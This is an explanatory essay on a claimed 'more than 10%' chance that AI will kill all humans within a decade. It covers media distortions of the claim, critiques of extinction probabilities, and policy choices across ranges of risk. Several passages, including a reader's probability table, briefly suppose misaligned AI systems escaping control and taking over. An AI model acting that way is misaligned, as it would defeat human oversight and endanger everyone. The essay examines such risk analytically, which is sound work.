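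He did not explain how superintelligence might lead to extinction, an omission that GDN Online noted. He also gave no upper limit, so "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 90%. He did not say whether he had allowed for new laws or an agreed pause, although Coxon had just written that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary.

Hubinger also didn't say how likely superintelligence is to arrive within the decade, so readers can't tell whether he thinks it is likely to arrive and probably survivable, or unlikely to arrive but very dangerous if it does.

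Even if "more than 10%" means just over 10%, it is well above what most forecasters expect. In June, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is a smaller disaster than the one in the statement, and the forecast allows fourteen more years for it to happen.

### How the deadline became 2030

Hubinger never mentioned 2030, but several writers gave it as his deadline. The date probably came from Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes posts by Hubinger, Coxon and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

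| Author of the post | Outcome | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly in the next few years | None |

The phrases "the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" are easy to confuse, but the first means about four years from now and the second means ten. Axios introduced all three posts as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and credits the result to Coxon, although the article itself correctly gives Hubinger's name and deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger accurately but a few sentences later describes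 the claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030".

The change makes the claim much stronger. If the risk of extinction is 10% over ten years and the same in every year, the risk by the end of 2030 is about 4.4%. If it were 10% by the end of 2030 and continued at the same rate, the ten-year risk would be about 22%. Hubinger's own figure for 2030 may well be lower than 4.4%, because he was worried about systems that nobody has built yet.

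Other versions changed other parts. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left the deadline out of its headline. Briefly's *Shut It Down* misidentified Hubinger as a former employee, which makes the statement sound like a complaint about an old employer. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards". With that condition, the overall estimate could be below 10%. For example, if someone thinks extinction is 10% likely without proper safeguards and impossible with them, and gives the world an even chance of getting them, their overall estimate is 5%.

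Fortune (2026) cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey in support of Hubinger's figure, noting that the survey's 10% median for loss of control was close. But the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

### Inside and outside the laboratory

Many people treated Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as marketing before Anthropic's initial public offering, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Coxon had already denied that such warnings were a stunt, and wrote that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Admitting that a company has no plan for controlling its future products is also unlikely to help sell its shares. But Hubinger's motives, sincere or not, can't show whether 10% is a good estimate.

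Axios suggests that researchers and the public understood the number differently. To researchers, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To most other people it sounds like a measured failure rate, and nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. If 10% only means "very uncertain", nobody should use it to calculate how much to spend on prevention. If researchers actually believe the probability is 10%, the public is right to find it alarming.

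Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given the number in both senses. He told the BBC in September that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), he also thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. These remarks are hard to reconcile, though perhaps he meant that someone who knows so little should not be 99% confident of survival. But a risk can be very small even when we know little about it, as titotal's example of the Yellowstone volcano showed.

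Hinton's timeline has also changed more than his probability estimate. In the same interview he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten years or less. By October he was giving a 10–20% chance of extinction over the next few decades, a range he had used for some time. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Hinton had told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

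Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure in September. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he considers such predictions irresponsible and unscientific. According to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, he told an audience in San Francisco that they were hurtful. He argued that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gives it. That is true, but Huang has a financial interest in the dispute because Nvidia earns most of its money from AI.

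Hinton answered in an interview with the *Guardian*, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarises. He said he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison works just as well with 1%, since few people would get into that car either. The choice between 1% and 10% hardly matters if the purpose is only to show that the risk is serious, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to give up to reduce the risk.

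In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague experts accountable by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method is of little use for forecasts that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to confirm them. Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as those on the AIRO dashboard, because people can observe whether they happen and may learn something about the larger ones.

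Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Its planners hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have left them making the wrong product. Similarly, a government that learned the risk was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses, escaped AI systems or something else. A probability therefore needs an explanation beside it, but it can still be useful, just as the manufacturer would still have needed a forecast of demand to decide how many laptops to make.

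Other critics wanted the warning without the number. Jake Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that non-technical people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks researchers should explain publicly how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and complains that the public has to trust a person's reputation because there is no method to examine.

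### Frequencies, theories and judgement

Shendruk's case relies partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which makes a narrower and more careful argument. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify costly policies, such as restrictions on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and think companies may find them helpful.

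Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that a government must explain itself to people when it limits their freedom, and that in a liberal democracy it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a probability is the reason for a policy, whoever supplied it has to be able to justify it to a sceptic, unlike a bookmaker, whose odds nobody has to bet on. They think there are only three known ways to justify a probability.

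One way to estimate the risk is to count how often similar events have happened. The choice of comparison group might change a car insurer's estimate by perhaps 20%, but it can matter far more for AI extinction. A commenter under *ai might kill everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years. The commenter then uses judgement to lower this a hundredfold, to 1 in 10 million, because humans are resilient and live all over the world. Hubinger's figure for the same period is at least a million times higher. Someone who counted only the species that have met a more intelligent competitor would start much nearer to his figure.

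Theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, which nobody has observed. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extend the pattern to large ones. They can also use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how much dust an impact would throw up, and how much would ruin the world's harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalent is predicting when machines will match a brain's computing power. That prediction depends on much shakier assumptions, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such machines.

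Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judgement, the remaining basis for a forecast, can't replace past cases or theory because it has to draw on one or both of them, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining which. They read the explanations that participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found the kind of speculation that anyone might come up with. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe people out by cooling the planet to help computers run faster.

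Superforecasters earned their record mostly on short-run questions about other subjects, so it may not justify trusting their estimates of AI risk. Averaging many people's guesses doesn't help if they share the same biases. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect later estimates to move toward published medians, so opinions could converge without new evidence. The language models that gave a median of 10% when Kauk questioned them may be an example.

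Narayanan and Kapoor argue less convincingly that scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate rare risks. Because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, they conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. But if a forecaster finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible, the best answer under the logarithmic score is the average, about 0.5%, as they acknowledge in a footnote. That is fifty times the lower figure, but it is also the fair price for a bet, so the rule has not made the forecaster exaggerate.

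Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this unreliability matters because the choice of estimate could decide policy. If a government multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die, a 1% risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. A 0.01% risk amounts to 800,000, and nobody can show which of these guesses is better. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

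The argument is strong against anyone who offers a bare number as a reason for a law, but as a general rule it may exclude too much. Governments have to plan for nuclear war, although countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war and no theory predicts when leaders will use them again. They plan using judgement, and few people would want them to delay planning until they had something better.

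### Acting without a number

The most common reply is that people who decline to state probabilities still rely on them. Readers made this point in comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay. One wrote that preparing for one future often makes another worse, so any choice of priorities reflects a judgment about how likely each future is.

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. That loss is roughly a year of the world's output. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, because a tenth of 0.2% of $100 trillion is $20 billion. A government that rejects it purely because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if no minister has stated a figure.

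But the government's refusal reveals only that its estimate is below some threshold, and 0.1% and one in a billion would both lead it to refuse. It may also have refused for other reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work or thinking it unfair to the people who would pay. And showing that a decision implies a probability doesn't justify that probability. The reply shows that governments can't avoid judging likelihood, but Narayanan and Kapoor can still insist that governments explain their judgements.

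One reader hoped to infer probabilities from share prices, since investors in an AI company are betting on whether an accident will ruin it. Another pointed out that share prices can reflect the risk of a company's collapse but not the risk of human extinction, because someone who expects extinction has no reason to sell shares at a discount if they won't have time to spend the money.

### What words conceal

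Defenders of numbers also argue that words hide more than numbers do. Narayanan and Kapoor use words like "negligible", and people may disagree about how small that is. They come closest to a figure when they discuss Lina Khan's 15%, which she thought optimistic. They write that it is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call "techno-optimist", which puts their limit for that label at roughly 0.015%. That figure is more precise than "negligible", though it isn't their estimate of the risk.

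A forecaster who defends such numbers gives an example of how the numbers clarify a disagreement. One person puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack that used AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack is 1% likely and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks it is 80% likely and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

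The first person's numbers in the example are inconsistent, which supports the author's case in a way the author may not have intended. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance of extinction after one already give a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the person's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make them "more concerned".

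In the comments on AI Snake Oil, numbers exposed a gap in another person's reasoning. A reader who thought the risk was about 1 in 10,000 listed five things that would have to go wrong.

| Condition, given those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People build AGI | 95% | 95% |
| They build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy | 65% | 62% |
| Alignment fails for very powerful agents | 20% | 12% |
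| The misaligned systems are able to take over | 50% | 6.2% |
| No well-aligned AI stops them | 15% | 0.9% |

The result is about ninety times the reader's own estimate. The reader attributed the difference to two rules of thumb, that ideas resembling a doomsday cult's beliefs are usually wrong and that detailed predictions about the distant future usually are too. A second reader replied that listing people's biases could not show whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that one could list biases on the other side too. Without the numbers, neither of them would have seen that the first reader's confidence came almost entirely from the two rules rather than the five conditions.

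There is also evidence that rounding forecasts into words loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the broad categories that intelligence analysts express in words. The forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But those forecasts were on questions that were soon settled, so the result can't show that the difference between 3% and 4% is meaningful in estimates of extinction risk.

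### Scores and the burden of proof

Numeric forecasts can also, in principle, be graded. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Newspapers had been publishing confident articles on both sides, and readers could afterwards compare the forecasters' record with that of the articles.

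Hubinger's statement can't be graded in this way. If people are still here in September 2036, that will favour a critic who said 0.1% over someone who said 10% by a factor of only 1.11, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check. Hubinger's reasons are easier to test, because people should know within a few years whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves as quickly as he fears. But in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction, so testing his reasons may not show whether his estimate is right.

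A further objection is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and several readers asked how they could know this. One agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high. Others argued that people would expect their governments to prepare for an alien spaceship on its way to Earth, even though it would have no precedent and no theory to explain it.

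Narayanan and Kapoor answer that only those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of justifying their probabilities. This is a reasonable principle for most laws, because a country that regulates too late can usually repair the damage. It is less convincing for extinction, which can't be repaired. But reversing the burden would be no better, since anyone who could imagine a catastrophe could then stop any new technology. One reader added that halting AI might itself have enormous downsides.

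A burden of proof settles what to do when evidence is missing, but a lack of evidence still doesn't show that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk compares the probability of disaster under two policies, so it needs the same kind of support they demand from others.

Their more recent writing puts less weight on this dispute. In November 2026 they published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with the researcher Rishi Bommasani. The three describe AI as transformative and expect rapid improvement to continue. They treat automated AI research as a serious possibility but don't assume it would lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects on the world will depend mostly on people and organisations, which change slowly. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they consider resilience the most neglected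 form of protection. Hubinger worries about the step they don't assume, from automated research to superintelligence. People who disagree about that step could still agree on making hospitals and power grids able to withstand an attack.

### Decisions that hold across a range

Policies of that kind don't require a single probability. A government could instead start with a range of estimates that it considers reasonable, and compare its options at several points within it. Suppose the range for a catastrophe costing $100 trillion is 0.01% to 10% over the next decade, and the government can choose only one of three policies:

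- It can do nothing.
- It can strengthen defences for $20 billion, which removes a tenth of the risk and also prevents $30 billion of ordinary cybercrime.
- It can arrange a long pause in AI development, which removes 80% of the risk but gives up $3 trillion in benefits.

The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected cost of the remaining risk, in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
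|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Strengthen defences | −1 | 890 | 8,990 |
| Long pause | 3,002 | 3,200 | 5,000 |

Strengthening defences is better than doing nothing at every risk estimate in the range, so Hubinger and his critics could agree on it without settling their argument. It would be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe were zero, because the crime it prevents costs more than the defences do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of policy.

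The pause is better than the defences only if the risk is above about 4.3%. People who disagree about the pause therefore need to settle only whether the risk is above or below that level. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% doesn't need to argue with someone who estimates it at 1%, because both estimates are below it.

When no policy is best across the whole range, the government needs a further rule, and different rules lead to different choices. It might choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the largest amount by which the policy could turn out worse than the best alternative. The maximum regret is $3,990 billion for the defences, if the risk is 10%, and $3,003 billion for the pause, if the risk is 0.01%, so the government would choose the pause. If the top of the range were 5% instead of 10%, the maximum regret for the defences would be only $490 billion, and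 the government would choose the defences.

Whoever sets the top of the range can therefore decide the policy, just as whoever chose the single number could. A range of 0.01% to 10% also contains assumptions that a reader can't see, as do the example's estimates of the benefits of AI and the effect of a pause. One reader on AI Snake Oil suggested that forecasters make such assumptions visible by writing down a distribution for every uncertain quantity, stating how the quantities are related, and testing which assumptions change the result most. Without data to correct the assumptions, the output would still be opinion, as the reader accepted, but critics could see where to disagree.

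### How people hear numbers, words and ranges

Much of the dispute depends on how listeners respond to a number, which psychologists have partly tested. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found in *Show Me the Numbers* that people take a precise estimate as a sign of confidence and prefer advice from those who give one. This supports Gold's worry that a percentage sounds like expertise. But "more than 10%" is a round figure with no upper limit, so Hubinger's job title probably did more than precision to make it sound authoritative.

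Numbers may make people who read risk estimates more cautious, contrary to what critics fear. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals descriptions of risky operations, with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to approve the operations and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

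Readers can also misunderstand risk estimates given in words. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses phrases with fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested these phrases in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* and found that readers typically took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning. If people read company reports in the same way, they may take "very low" to mean a higher risk than the company intends, with no published figure to correct the misreading.

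Experts sometimes avoid giving ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower. Both the range and the verbal statement made people see the figure as less certain. Trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

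Later work has mostly agreed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a range around COVID-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while vague statements that uncertainty existed could damage trust in both. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports eleven studies in which people received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or probabilities.

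These results favour stating a range over both a bare figure and a vague warning, but they come from much easier topics, such as unemployment, which statisticians can measure and report with narrow ranges. No participant had to interpret a range whose top is a thousand times its bottom, or a risk that includes their own death. A simple test would be to show different groups "more than 10%", "between 0.01% and 10%" and "a serious risk", then ask each group how likely it thinks extinction is, how far it trusts the speaker and which policies it would support.
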